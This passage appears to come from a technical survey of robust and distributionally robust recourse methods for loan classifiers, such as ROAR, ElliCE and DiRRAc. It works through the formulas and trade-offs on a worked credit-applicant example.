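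In the loan example, the cost of robust advice rises as the ball grows, until no action works. At r = 0.5 the cost is about 1.73, more than three times the cost of reaching the boundary. At r = 1 no action works, because the ball now includes a classifier that refuses everybody, with zero weight on income and savings and a cutoff of 1. No lender would adopt this classifier, but including it in the set leaves the applicant without any advice. Turbal and colleagues prove that the same happens for neural networks whose final constant term is negative, once the set is wide enough to include a network whose last-layer weights are all zero.

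They also show that sets of the same width can allow quite different changes in behaviour for two networks that make identical predictions. Multiplying the first layer of a two-layer network by ten and dividing the second by ten does not change its predictions if it uses ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged). But a limit of 0.1 on the change in each weight allows different changes in behaviour before and after the rescaling.

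Defenders of worst-case advice can answer that the cost comes from solving the optimization problem poorly or from choosing a poor set of future classifiers. Both replies have some merit.

### Solving the problem exactly

Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025), in *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, define the price of an action as its worst-case loss plus λ times its cost, which is the quantity ROAR tries to minimise. When the model change is limited to an l1 ball, the worst change puts the whole allowance on the single parameter whose entry in x is largest. Each of the d parameters can go up or down, so there are only 2d candidates for the worst change. For each candidate, their algorithm finds the best action among the profiles for which that candidate is the worst, then keeps the action with the lowest price. They prove that this finds the lowest possible price for linear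 scores, including logistic regression.

They state the theorem for every l^p ball with finite p, but the proof works only for p = 1. At (0.893, 0.774), changing one parameter by 0.1 lowers the score by at most 0.1, but a change of l2 length 0.1 spread over all three parameters can lower it by 0.155. Their experiments use p = 1.

With logistic regression and the same l1 ball, ROAR's price was 21% to 100% above the optimum on German credit data and 63% to 2,500% above it on small-business loans. The excess probably comes from ROAR's step sizes and stopping rule. Kyaw and colleagues suggest instead that gradient searches struggle because the problem is non-convex, meaning that it can have misleading local minima. That can't be the reason here, because with the logistic loss used in the experiments, each classifier's loss is a convex function of x, and the maximum of convex functions is convex.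 Whatever the cause, some of the increase in price that seemed to come from guarding against classifier changes was due to a poor search.

Switching from the l1 ball to a box of the same width raised the optimal price by 14% to 210%. Some increase was inevitable because the box contains the ball.

The exact method is slow, averaging 188 seconds per person on the German data and 668 on the small-business data, compared with 0.3 for ROAR. It also ignores actionability constraints, so a lender has to adjust the output afterwards. With that adjustment, it could not reach the highest levels of worst-case validity on the German data. Against a classifier trained on later small-business loans, the exact method beat ROAR where validity was high, but the box version of ROAR gave a better trade-off between validity and the size of the recommended change at lower levels.

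### Limiting the set to models that fit the data

Turbal and colleagues change the set itself. Their method, ElliCE, takes as its uncertainty set their approximate Rashomon set, which depends on the loss allowance ε and the steepness matrix H. This region is an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, and they prove that the lowest score any member gives to x is

θ·x − √(2ε·xᵀH⁻¹x).

An action is robust when this value is at least zero. If H is the identity matrix, the formula reduces to the l2 margin condition with r = √(2ε). Otherwise, the penalty is larger when x relies on weights that the data constrain only weakly.

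Suppose the steepness values are 2 for the income weight and 0.5 for the savings weight, as before, and 2 for the cutoff. With ε = 0.01, the lowest-cost robust profile is (0.96, 0.79), at a cost of 0.71. The smallest ball that contains this ellipsoid has radius 0.2, and its lowest-cost robust profile is (0.98, 0.94), at a cost of 0.84. With the ball, the applicant needs about £1,150 more in savings to guard against classifiers that fit the data badly.

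For linear classifiers and l2 cost, Turbal and colleagues also prove that there is only one lowest-cost robust action, that a small error in recording someone's present profile shifts their advice by no more than the size of the error, and that increasing ε always raises the cost for anyone who still has to change their profile. For neural networks, ElliCE freezes every layer but the last, so its guarantee doesn't cover networks that differ in earlier layers.

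In their tests on small networks trained to predict diabetes, 98% of ElliCE's actions worked on every network retrained with a new seed, compared with 86% of ROAR's. When they perturbed the weights instead, as in their FICO test, the figures were 98% for ElliCE and 31% for ROAR. ElliCE's actions were longer, at 3.22 against 1.86 in the perturbation test, but on the diabetes data ElliCE was also more robust at equal length. On the German data, one unconstrained action required a 44-year-old to wait until age 54. With age fixed, ElliCE's action was instead to take a smaller loan over a shorter period.

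ElliCE addresses the objection that absurd classifiers determine the advice. But H describes only the present records, so the ellipsoid may leave out the classifier that a recession would produce. Turbal and colleagues tested what they call data shift by training the evaluation models on a separate part of each dataset. Both parts came from the same shuffled records, however, so the test did not involve any change in real-world conditions.

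### A list of actual rivals

A lender that has trained several good models could require all of them to approve. Jabbari (2026), in *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, does this for sets that can mix linear models, neural networks and decision trees. The method seeks the action within the person's budget that has the lowest worst-case loss across the models. It starts with equal weight on every model, finds the best action for the weighted loss, shifts weight towards the models on which that action has a high loss, and repeats. For linear models, a shortcut is to maximise the lowest score in the set directly, which is a second-order cone program, a standard type of convex problem.

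Jabbari also measured how much requiring a single action for all models reduces success. With 24 linear models of the German data and a budget of 2, an action within budget existed for 92.5% of person–model pairs. For 64.4% of people, every model had an action within budget, though it could differ between models. For 57.2%, one action within budget satisfied all 24. Most of the drop from 92.5% to 57.2% therefore came from the strictest models being hard to satisfy within budget, and little came from different models requiring different actions. With a budget of 5, the method succeeded for 99.7% of people.

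Advice that works for every model on a list may still fail if the lender's next model isn't on it. Jabbari drew 50 further models from an ellipsoid like ElliCE's and checked whether all of them approved. On the German data with a budget of 5, Jabbari's actions passed for 99% of people and ElliCE's for 27%. On Give Me Some Credit, a larger lending dataset, with a budget of 50, Jabbari's passed for none and ElliCE's for 99%, even though both had satisfied every model on the original list. A short list can evidently miss the directions in which near-best models differ, while protection against a whole ellipsoid can require larger changes than a person is able to make.

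### Softening the worst case

Noorani and colleagues keep the list but give up the requirement that every model approve. They assign each model a probability and replace the maximum loss with

(1/k)·ln(average of e^(k·loss)),

where k > 0 expresses how much the lender fears the bad cases. Suppose nine of ten equally likely models give an action a loss of 0.2 and the tenth gives it 0.9. The average loss is 0.27. The formula gives 0.30 at k = 1, 0.67 at k = 10 and 0.88 at k = 100, and they prove that it approaches the maximum, 0.9, as k grows. The worst-case approach is thus one end of a scale, and a lender can choose a point short of it.

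But this requires the lender to supply a probability for every model. *Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2023) starts from a best estimate of these probabilities and guards against an ambiguity set, which contains every distribution close enough to that estimate to be plausible.

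## Guarding against the worst distribution of future classifiers

An uncertainty set treats all the classifiers in it alike, but a lender usually knows that some are more likely than others. The lender would consider a savings weight of 0.79 after retraining more likely than one of 0.6, even if it can't rule out 0.6. Using this knowledge requires probabilities, and the lender has only rough estimates of them.

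Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare three ways of deciding under uncertainty. Stochastic programming assumes a probability distribution and picks the decision that does best on average. It is sensitive to errors in that distribution, since an optimiser tends to favour decisions that look good only because of them. Robust optimisation, covered in the previous section, uses no probabilities. Distributionally robust optimisation uses probabilities but treats the true distribution as unknown. It gathers the plausible distributions into an ambiguity set and picks the decision that does best under the worst of them. The approach goes back to Herbert Scarf's 1958 work on a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

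To justify planning for the worst distribution, Kuhn and colleagues point to evidence that people dislike unknown odds. In Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture. This shows that such caution is common, but not how much of it is right for a lender, whose caution requires applicants to make larger changes.

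### Minimising the risk within a cost budget

*Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* applies this approach to recourse, with a method named DiRRAc. The future parameters are a random vector θ̃, and DiRRAc solves

minimise over x in A(x0): the highest probability that θ̃·x < 0 under any distribution in the ambiguity set, subject to c(x, x0) ≤ δ.

The number δ is the highest cost the advice may impose on the applicant. DiRRAc fixes this limit and looks for the advice with the lowest risk, whereas the methods in the previous sections mostly look for the lowest cost that achieves approval.

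DiRRAc uses only the estimated mean θ̂ and covariance matrix Σ̂ of the future parameters. The covariance matrix describes how much each parameter varies and which ones vary together. One can estimate both by training 100 classifiers, each on a random 80% of the present data, and taking the mean and covariance of their parameters. Without access to the training data, one can use the present parameters as the mean and assume a covariance.

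For the loan example, suppose the mean is the present classifier, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8 and a cutoff of 1, and each of the three parameters varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The covariance matrix is then 0.01 times the identity. DiRRAc can also mix several distributions, one for each kind of change the lender foresees, but one is enough to show how it works.

### The Gelbrich distance

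To decide which distributions are plausible, DiRRAc needs a distance between one mean and covariance and another. It uses the Gelbrich distance,

G = √( ‖θ − θ̂‖² + Tr[Σ + Σ̂ − 2(Σ̂^½ Σ Σ̂^½)^½] ),

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term measures how far the mean has moved, and the trace term measures how much the spread has changed. When the parameters vary independently, the trace term is the sum of the squared changes in their standard deviations. The Gelbrich distance is then the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists, each containing the means and standard deviations.

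The ambiguity set is a ball of radius ρ (rho). It contains every distribution whose mean and covariance lie within a Gelbrich distance ρ of the estimates. With ρ = 0.05, the loan applicant's ball includes distributions in which the savings weight

- has a mean of 0.75 and an unchanged standard deviation of 0.1,
- has an unchanged mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.15, or
- has a mean of 0.77 and a standard deviation of 0.14.

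The Gelbrich ball limits how wrong the estimates can be, whereas the l2 ball that Upadhyay and colleagues use in ROAR limits how far the classifier's parameters can move. An l2 ball of radius 0.05 around the present parameters excludes any future classifier with a cutoff of 1.1. A Gelbrich ball of radius 0.05 excludes no individual classifier, and a cutoff of 1.1 will come up quite often even if the estimates are exactly right, because it is just one standard deviation above the mean.

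The ball also doesn't restrict the distribution's shape. Even when ρ is zero, it contains every distribution with the estimated mean and covariance, whereas some other ambiguity sets shrink to a single distribution as their radius goes to zero.

*Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (Nguyen, Shafiee and colleagues, 2021) develops the theory of these balls for investment portfolios. It compares the Gelbrich distance with the 2-Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The two distances are equal for normal distributions, and for other pairs the Gelbrich distance is never larger. The Gelbrich ball of radius ρ therefore contains every distribution within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the estimated one, and usually many more.

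### From the ball to a formula

The ball contains infinitely many distributions, so the lender can't check them one by one. Fortunately, the worst case has a formula. Define three numbers for a proposed action x:

- A = −θ̂·x, which is minus the average future score,
- B = √(xᵀΣ̂x), the standard deviation of the future score, and
- C = ρ‖x‖.

The derivation has four steps.

1. Whether the action fails depends only on the score θ̃·x. This turns a problem about a whole list of parameters into a problem about one random number, with mean −A and standard deviation B. The step works because the classifier is linear.

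2. Suppose first that the mean and standard deviation are exactly right and only the shape is unknown. Let z be the mean score divided by its standard deviation. Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that if z is positive, the score falls to zero or below with probability at most 1/(1 + z²). Some distributions reach this limit, so it can't be improved without further assumptions.

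3. Now let the mean and covariance move within the ball. The most harmful change shifts the average parameters a distance m directly against x and spreads them out along x by a distance s, where m² + s² = ρ². The mean score falls by m‖x‖ and its standard deviation rises by s‖x‖, so z becomes (−A − m‖x‖) / (B + s‖x‖). Rearranging gives −A − zB = (m + zs)‖x‖. The largest possible value of m + zs is ρ√(1 + z²), so the lowest z satisfies

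 A + zB + C√(1 + z²) = 0.

4. Let t = 1/√(1 + z²), so that the failure probability is t². The equation becomes At + B√(1 − t²) + C = 0. Moving the square root to one side and squaring gives the quadratic (A² + B²)t² + 2ACt + C² − B² = 0, and its larger root solves the original equation.

The worst-case failure probability is therefore

[ (−AC + B√(A² + B² − C²)) / (A² + B²) ]²

as long as A + C is negative. If A + C is zero or more, the ball includes distributions whose average score is zero or below, and the worst-case failure probability is 1. When ρ is zero, C is zero too, and the formula reduces to Cantelli's bound, B²/(A² + B²).

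*Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* derives the same formula using value-at-risk, which banks use to measure the loss they will exceed only with some small probability. Step 3 here follows Nguyen and colleagues' description of the worst mean and covariance in the ball.

There is also a version for lenders willing to assume that the future parameters are normally distributed. The worst mean and covariance are the same, so z is the same, and in closed form it is

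z = (A² − C²) / (−AB + C√(A² + B² − C²)).

Only the last step changes. The worst-case failure probability is now 1 − Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The formula again holds only when A + C is negative, which for normal distributions means that the worst-case failure probability is below one half.

Since 1/(1 + z²) and 1 − Φ(z) both fall as z rises, the action that minimises one also minimises the other. With one distribution, the same ρ and the same budget, the general and normal versions should therefore give the applicant the same advice. They differ only in the risk they report. Any difference in their advice in single-distribution tests must come from the numerical search or its settings.

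### How risky is one action?

Suppose we want to know how likely the lender's next classifier is to refuse a loan applicant who reaches the profile (1.003, 0.920). The applicant reaches it by moving 0.838 in the direction of the weights, which requires about £5,400 more in savings and an income half a standard deviation higher. The present score is 0.338, the length of x is 1.689, and the margin is 0.2, so A = −0.338 and B = 0.169. With ρ = 0.05, C = 0.084.

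| Assumed shape of the distribution | Mean and covariance exactly right (ρ = 0) | Mean and covariance within ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 20% | 40.4% |
| Symmetric | 12.5% | 33.9% |
| Symmetric with a single peak | 5.6% | 15.1% |
| Normal | 2.3% | 11.2% |

DiRRAc covers the first and last rows. The two middle rows use the corresponding formulas that Nguyen and colleagues derive for value-at-risk.

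The 2.3% comes from an ordinary probability calculation. The average score is two standard deviations above zero, and a normal variable falls at least that far below its mean 2.3% of the time. The calculation assumes that the lender's estimates are correct and that the lender knows the shape of the distribution, including the tails, where it has the least data.

The 20% comes from keeping the estimated mean and standard deviation but dropping the assumption about the distribution's shape. In the distribution behind it, the score is essentially zero with probability 20% and 0.42 with probability 80%. This distribution matches both estimates, but it is hard to imagine how retraining would produce it. Kuhn and colleagues point out the same problem with ambiguity sets based on means and variances in general, which always include implausible distributions that a lender with plenty of data could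 safely rule out.

The 11.2% figure assumes that the distribution is still normal but allows for small errors in the estimates. In the worst case, the average weights fall to about 0.58 and 0.78 and the average cutoff rises to 1.02, which reduces the average score from 0.338 to 0.284. The standard deviation of the score also rises, from 0.169 to 0.234. Together, these modest changes multiply the probability of failure by about five.

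The 40.4% allows for both kinds of error. It is a valid upper bound on the chance of refusal if the true mean and covariance are in the ball, but it isn't a forecast. A lender would mislead the applicant by telling them they had a 40% chance of being refused, or by quoting 2.3% without stating its assumptions.

All these figures depend heavily on the assumed covariance. When the training data are unavailable, *Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* suggests a variance of 0.1 for each parameter, ten times the variance used here. With that variance and ρ = 0, the chance of failure for the same profile rises from 2.3% to 26% for a normal distribution, and the bound for any distribution rises from 20% to 71%.

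### Finding the action

DiRRAc uses projected gradient descent, a gradient search that returns to the permitted region whenever a step leaves it.

1. Define the permitted region. A profile must satisfy the actionability constraints, cost no more than δ, and have an average score that exceeds ρ‖x‖ by at least a tiny amount ε.
2. Start at the point in this region closest to the applicant's present profile.
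3. Calculate the direction in which the worst-case failure probability falls fastest, and take a step that way.
4. If the new point is outside the region, replace it with the nearest point inside.
5. If the failure probability hasn't fallen by enough, shorten the step to 70% of its length and try again.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times.

The tiny amount ε is there because the formula requires A + C to be strictly below zero, and a minimum might not exist on a region that excludes its boundary.

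The region can also be empty, so before searching, the lender has to find the smallest budget that allows any action by minimising the cost subject to the other conditions in step 1. For the loan applicant with ρ = 0.05, this budget is about 0.574. The lender will get an answer at this budget, but with no useful assurance, as the next table shows.

| Budget (l2 cost) | Worst-case failure, any distribution | Worst-case failure, normal |
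|---|---|---|
| 0.574 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.838 | 40.4% | 11.2% |
| 1.0 | 24.8% | 4.1% |
| 1.5 | 10.6% | 0.2% |

In this example a larger budget always lowers the risk, so DiRRAc uses all of it. The method therefore doesn't determine how far an applicant should go. Someone has to decide that when setting the budget, and the table suggests that the right choice depends a lot on whether they believe the normal assumption.

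Larger changes also bring diminishing returns. The applicant's features multiply the uncertainty in the parameters, so the standard deviation of the score grows with income and savings. However far the applicant moves, the bound that holds for any distribution never falls below about 2.2%.

The proof for the search promises only that it approaches a stationary point, where no small permitted step would lower the failure probability. With a single distribution, the lender can get a firmer guarantee. For a fixed failure probability β, the actions that keep the risk at or below β under every distribution in the ball are those with

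θ̂·x ≥ κ√(xᵀΣ̂x) + ρ√(1 + κ²)·‖x‖, where κ = √((1 − β)/β).

This condition is convex, like those Nguyen and colleagues use to optimise portfolios efficiently. The lender can check whether any action within the budget satisfies it, lower or raise β accordingly, and repeat until β is close to its best possible value.

Both routes assume that the permitted profiles form a convex region, meaning any point on the line between two permitted profiles is also permitted. This assumption is reasonable for savings but not for yes-or-no features. DiRRAc's tests let such features take any value between 0 and 1, so its output may need rounding into something a person can do. After rounding, the calculated risk no longer applies exactly.

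### Is this less cautious than robust optimisation?

*Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* also argues that robust optimisation is too cautious, because it may guard against a pathological classifier, and that a distributional approach avoids this. Kyaw and colleagues suggest distributionally robust optimisation as a possible way to lower the price of recourse. The formulas make it possible to test the claim.

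DiRRAc permits an action only if A + C < 0. Written out, this is

θ̂·x > ρ‖x‖,

which is the l2 margin condition from the previous section, except that equality isn't enough. So every action that DiRRAc permits would also survive every classifier in an l2 ball of radius ρ around the mean. The smallest budget that permits any action is the cost of the robust ball's advice at the same radius. At equal radii, then, DiRRAc never asks for less than robust optimisation does. It usually asks for more, because an action that barely meets the condition has a worst-case failure probability of nearly 100%.

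The radii measure different things. In DiRRAc, the covariance accounts for the ordinary scatter of future classifiers, so ρ only has to cover errors in the estimates and can be much smaller than the radius of a robust ball. A better comparison is between what each approach requires to meet the same target, such as a failure probability of at most 5%. The usual way to guarantee this with a robust ball is to make it large enough to contain 95% of future classifiers. If these are normally distributed, as in the loan example, the radius is about 0.28.

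| Protection | Margin needed | l2 cost of moving along the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, estimates exactly right | 0.164 | 0.77 |
| Normal distribution, estimates within ρ = 0.05 | 0.261 | 0.97 |
| Every classifier in a ball that holds 95% of them | 0.280 | 1.01 |
| Any distribution, estimates exactly right | 0.436 | 1.47 |
| Any distribution, estimates within ρ = 0.05 | 0.660 | 2.75 |

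The claim is right about the first two rows. A robust ball requires too large a margin here because many of the classifiers outside it would also approve the applicant. A probabilistic method can count those approvals and use a smaller margin, but this reduction depends on assuming a normal distribution. The general version of DiRRAc, the paper's main method, requires a larger margin than the robust ball does. With ρ = 0.05, the required change is almost three times as large. The applicant would need about £17,600 more in savings, instead of about £6,500, along with a much higher income.

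The general version guards against more than the ball does, since the 95% figure relies on the normal assumption. It is therefore the more cautious of the two, and it protects against a pathological distribution instead of a pathological classifier.

For a fixed failure probability and ρ = 0, the convex condition above is θ̂·x ≥ κ√(xᵀΣ̂x). The ellipsoid condition that Turbal and colleagues derived for ElliCE has the same form, with the inverse of the steepness matrix H in place of Σ̂ and √(2ε) in place of κ. Keeping the failure probability below β under every distribution with a given mean and covariance is therefore the same as requiring approval from every classifier in a certain ellipsoid. For linear classifiers, distributional and set-based methods differ in how the lender arrives at the set of classifiers and whether the lender can attach a probability to it.

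In the loan example, once the budget is fixed, DiRRAc, its normal version, and a robust method that protects against the largest l2 ball within the budget would all choose the profile with the largest margin. This is because every parameter has the same variance and varies independently, so the failure probability depends only on the action's margin. The advice can differ when the lender is more certain of some parameters than others. If the savings weight is volatile and the income weight is stable, a method that accounts for this difference, which an l2 ball can't, will steer the applicant towards income.

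This suggests that the best reasons to use DiRRAc with one distribution are that it uses the covariance and reports a probability. Its advice is less cautious only under particular choices of the shape, ρ and the budget. A test in which DiRRAc's advice has a lower cost than ROAR's isn't enough to show that the method itself is less cautious, because the budget limits DiRRAc's cost directly and, as Kyaw and colleagues showed, ROAR's search often stops well short of the best action.

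### What does ρ stand for?

The literature offers a statistical answer. Suppose the lender has N independent draws of the future parameters and estimates their mean and covariance in the usual way. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the true mean and covariance lie in the ball with probability at least 1 − η if the radius is

ρ = (c₁ + c₂·ln(1/η)) / √N,

where c₁ and c₂ are constants that depend on the true distribution, whose tails must not be too heavy. So four times as many draws allow a ball half as wide. The rate doesn't get worse as the number of parameters grows, which is a real advantage over the usual guarantees for Wasserstein balls.

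But the lender has classifiers trained on random parts of its present records, not draws of the future parameters. These classifiers show only how much the parameters vary from one sample of today's applicants to another. If the lender trains 10,000 of them instead of 100, the formula makes ρ ten times smaller, though the lender has learned nothing about how a recession next year would change the parameters. The lender would need a history of independent retrainings under changing conditions to use the formula as intended, and a lender that retrains once a year might have ten or twenty.

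*Conformal-DRO* (Zhang and Zhu, 2026) describes a problem in medical decisions that more data can't solve. Patients with identical records can have different chances of responding to a treatment, and a doctor sees only one outcome from each. With enough patients, the doctor could learn the average distribution exactly and still not know the distribution for the next patient. The same seems true of retraining, even with a long history. The next classifier will come from one particular year, and the average over many years doesn't reveal what kind of year it will be. On this view, ρ shouldn't shrink to zero as the data accumulate, because it covers variation between years as well as estimation error.

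The lender can instead choose ρ by judgement, as a limit on how far it thinks its estimates could be wrong. This is easier because ρ is in the same units as the parameters. A lender that expects a recession to raise its cutoff by 0.1 on average needs a ρ of at least 0.1 for the ball to include that change. With ρ = 0.1, the worst-case failure probability for the profile (1.003, 0.920) rises to 23% for normal distributions and 64% for any distribution. If the cutoff does rise by 0.1 on average and nothing else changes, the actual failure probability for a normal distribution is about 8%. Like a range centred on the present weights, the ball allows for changes in every direction, so a lender that can predict the change would do better to move the mean and keep ρ small.

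The effect of ρ also depends on the units of the features. If the lender measured savings in thousands of pounds instead of standard deviations of £8,000, the savings weight would be 0.1 instead of 0.8. A ρ of 0.05 would then allow its mean to fall by half, which implies far greater distrust of the estimates. Nguyen and colleagues describe a variant of the distance that weights the parameters differently, so the lender can correct for units or allow more error in parameters that it can estimate only poorly from its data. DiRRAc uses the unweighted distance, so its results depend on how the lender scales each feature.

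The worst distribution in the ball is different for each applicant, because it shifts the parameters against that applicant's own profile. The lender, however, will use the same new classifier for everyone, and a distribution that is worst for somebody with high savings and a modest income won't usually be worst for somebody with the opposite profile. Kyaw and colleagues make a similar distinction when they test actions against a separate worst classifier for each person and against a single worst classifier for the whole group. The average of the applicants' worst-case failure probabilities is therefore an upper limit on the share the lender should expect to refuse, and the true worst case for the group may be well below it.

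## Several kinds of change at once: the average or the worst failure probability

A lender may expect more than one kind of change to its classifier. In most years it retrains the classifier on slightly newer records, and the parameters hardly change. In occasional years whole industries lay off staff, and the income on an application form becomes a much weaker predictor of repayment.

*Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* represents several possible kinds of change with a mixture model of the future parameters. The lender lists K mixture components, each a kind of model shift with its own estimated mean θ̂ₖ and covariance Σ̂ₖ. The lender also gives each component a weight p̂ₖ, the probability that this kind of shift will happen, and the weights add up to 1. For example, the loan applicant's lender might list two components.

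| Component | Mixture weight | Mean income weight | Mean savings weight | Mean cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retraining | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Mass layoffs | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1.0 | 1 |

In both components, each parameter varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the covariance is 0.01 times the identity. When ρ is zero, the worst-case failure probability is 1/(1 + z²), where z is the action's margin divided by 0.1.

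Two actions have nearly the same cost. Action a raises both features, to (1.145, 1.095), which requires about £6,800 more in savings and a much higher income. Action b raises only savings, by about £8,400, to (0.5, 1.305).

| Action | Margin, ordinary | Margin, layoffs | Failure, ordinary | Failure, layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a (l2 cost 1.06) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| b (l2 cost 1.05) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

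Action a is safer in an ordinary year and much riskier after layoffs, because it depends partly on income. Which should the lender recommend?

### Averaging over the components

DiRRAc's main objective is the average. Each component has its own Gelbrich ball, with a radius ρₖ that can differ between components, and the ambiguity set contains every mixture that keeps the estimated mixture weights and takes each component from its own ball. The worst distribution in one ball doesn't restrict the choice in another, so the worst case for the whole mixture is the sum of the separate worst cases. Writing fₖ(x) for the worst-case failure probability in component k, which the single-component formula gives, the lender solves

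minimise over x: p̂₁·f₁(x) + … + p̂ₖ·fₖ(x),

subject to the cost budget and the actionability constraints. Action a scores 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.14 and action b scores 0.20, so the lender recommends a.

The lender could instead have pooled everything into one mean and one covariance. Pooling discards information, so when ρ is zero it can never give a smaller bound than keeping the components separate. Here the pooled bound is almost the same, at 0.148 for a and 0.20 for b. Keeping the components separate matters mainly because it reveals the 0.50.

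The average also depends on the assumed shape of the distributions. With one component, the general and normal versions of DiRRAc give the same advice, but with several they may not. If the components are normal, action a fails 0.13% of the time in an ordinary year and 15.9% after layoffs, while action b fails 2.3% of the time in both. The two actions then have the same average failure probability when layoffs have a mixture weight of 0.136, compared with 0.25 without the normal assumption. A lender that puts the chance of layoffs at 0.2 would therefore recommend b under the normal version and a under the general one.

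The paper uses fₖ for two different quantities. In its proposition, fₖ is the failure probability, which is the square of another quantity. In its formula for the average, fₖ is that other quantity, which is squared inside the sum.

### Letting the mixture weights move

The mixture weights are often the least reliable numbers in the model. For example, Shyamalkumar and Wang (2026), in *Robust Optimal Portfolio in a Mixture Setting with Partial Ambiguity*, count three market crashes in 40 years and suggest 3/40, or 0.075, as the probability of a stressed market. They let this probability vary within an interval and surround the stressed component, for which data are scarce, with a ball of plausible distributions. They treat the normal component as known. A lender could do something similar by choosing a larger ρₖ for layoffs than for ordinary retraining.

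*Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* lets the mixture weights move in a different way, using a φ-divergence (phi-divergence). This measures how far a set of mixture weights p lies from the estimates p̂:

D(p, p̂) = Σ p̂ₖ·φ(pₖ/p̂ₖ),

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. A component whose mixture weight stays the same adds nothing. The lender picks a limit ε and minimises the highest average failure probability that any mixture weights with D(p, p̂) ≤ ε can produce.

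That highest average has a dual formula, which comes from a theorem by Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*. It equals the minimum, over λ ≥ 0 and any η, of

η + ελ + λ·Σ p̂ₖ·φ*((fₖ(x) − η)/λ),

where φ*(s) is the largest value of ts − φ(t) over t ≥ 0.

We can imagine an opponent who moves probability onto the components where the action is most likely to fail. The formula lets the opponent exceed a divergence of ε but subtracts a penalty of λ for each unit of divergence. It also subtracts η for each unit of probability, which stops the opponent from raising every mixture weight at once. The φ* term is the most the opponent can gain from component k, after both penalties, by multiplying its mixture weight by some t. The terms η and ελ add back the penalties on the amounts the opponent is allowed, a total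 probability of 1 and a divergence of ε. Any pair of penalties gives an upper bound on the worst average, and the pair with the lowest bound gives the worst average exactly.

The formula becomes simple for one common choice, φ(t) = (t − 1)², which Ben-Tal and colleagues call the modified χ² distance. Here φ*(s) = s + s²/4 as long as s is at least −2. Substituting this and minimising over η and then λ gives

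average failure probability + √ε × standard deviation of the failure probabilities across components,

as long as ε is small enough that no mixture weight falls to zero. The lender therefore penalises an action for being riskier in some futures than in others. Action a has an average of 0.14 and a standard deviation of 0.12. Action b fails equally often in both components, so its standard deviation is zero.

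| Rule | a | b | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with the estimated mixture weights (ε = 0) | 0.14 | 0.20 | a |
| ε = 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.20 | a |
| ε = 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | tie |
| ε = 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 | b |
| ε = 9 or more | 0.50 | 0.20 | b |

At ε = 0.25 the opponent can raise the mixture weight of layoffs from 0.1 to 0.25, where the two actions tie. At ε = 9 it can put all the weight on layoffs.

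Ben-Tal and colleagues also show how to set ε from data. If the estimates come from N independent observations, a 95% confidence set for two mixture weights under this divergence has ε = 3.84/N. If one of the lender's last ten retrainings followed mass layoffs, ε is 0.38, the worst average for a is 0.21, and the lender recommends b. If two of the last twenty did, the estimated mixture weight is still 0.1, but ε is 0.19, the worst average for a is 0.19, and the lender recommends a. The advice sensibly depends on the amount of evidence. However, the formula is accurate only for large N, and ten or twenty retrainings are few. The formula also assumes that the odds of each kind of change stay the same from year to year.

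The choice of φ matters most for changes that have never happened. A lender that estimates mixture weights by counting gives such a change a weight of zero. That weight stays at zero under the modified χ² distance or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, however large ε is, but it can become positive under the variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between the mixture weights.

### Dropping the mixture weights

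The worst-component objective does without mixture weights altogether:

minimise over x: the highest of f₁(x), …, fₖ(x).

Minimizing the highest failure probability favors b (0.20) over a (0.50). *Distributionally Robust Recourse Action* describes protection against wrong mixture weights as a trivial advantage of this objective, since no mixture weights appear in it. Minimizing the average failure probability under the worst possible mixture weights would give the same objective. An average can't exceed its largest member, so it is highest when all the weight is on one component, as *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) points out for investment problems.

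The paper's closed form for this objective leaves out the square, so the result isn't a probability. For action b, the formula gives √0.20, or about 0.45, instead of 0.20. The advice is the same, because squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order.

The choice between a and b exaggerates how much the two rules differ. If the applicant can reach any profile at an l2 cost of up to 1.065, the average rule recommends about (0.94, 1.22), which fails 10% of the time in an ordinary year and 28% after layoffs. The worst-component rule recommends about (0.53, 1.31), which fails 18% and 19% of the time. The average rule already trades a little safety in ordinary years for a lot after layoffs, because once an action is fairly safe in a component, extra margin there reduces the risk by less and less. But the worst-component rule still nearly doubles the applicant's risk in nine years out of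 ten, compared with the average rule.

### A very improbable component

Now suppose that mass layoffs have a mixture weight of 0.001. The average for a falls to 0.1004, half the figure for b. But b is still the better choice under the worst-component objective, because that objective doesn't use the mixture weights. This would be true even if the weight were zero and the lender had forgotten to delete the component. A pathological component can therefore determine the advice, just as a pathological classifier can in robust optimisation.

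The average objective partly shares this problem, because DiRRAc permits an action only if its worst-case failure probability is below 1 in every component, whatever the mixture weights. Suppose the lender adds a severe credit squeeze with a mean cutoff of 2 and a mixture weight of 0.001. The applicant would then have to move 1.5 to get a positive mean score in that component. DiRRAc would reject both a and b, and at a budget of 1.065 it would return no advice. If the lender dropped the requirement and counted the squeeze as a certain failure, the average for a would rise by less than 0.001. A lender using DiRRAc should therefore leave out components it considers negligible, or apply the requirement only to components above a minimum mixture weight.

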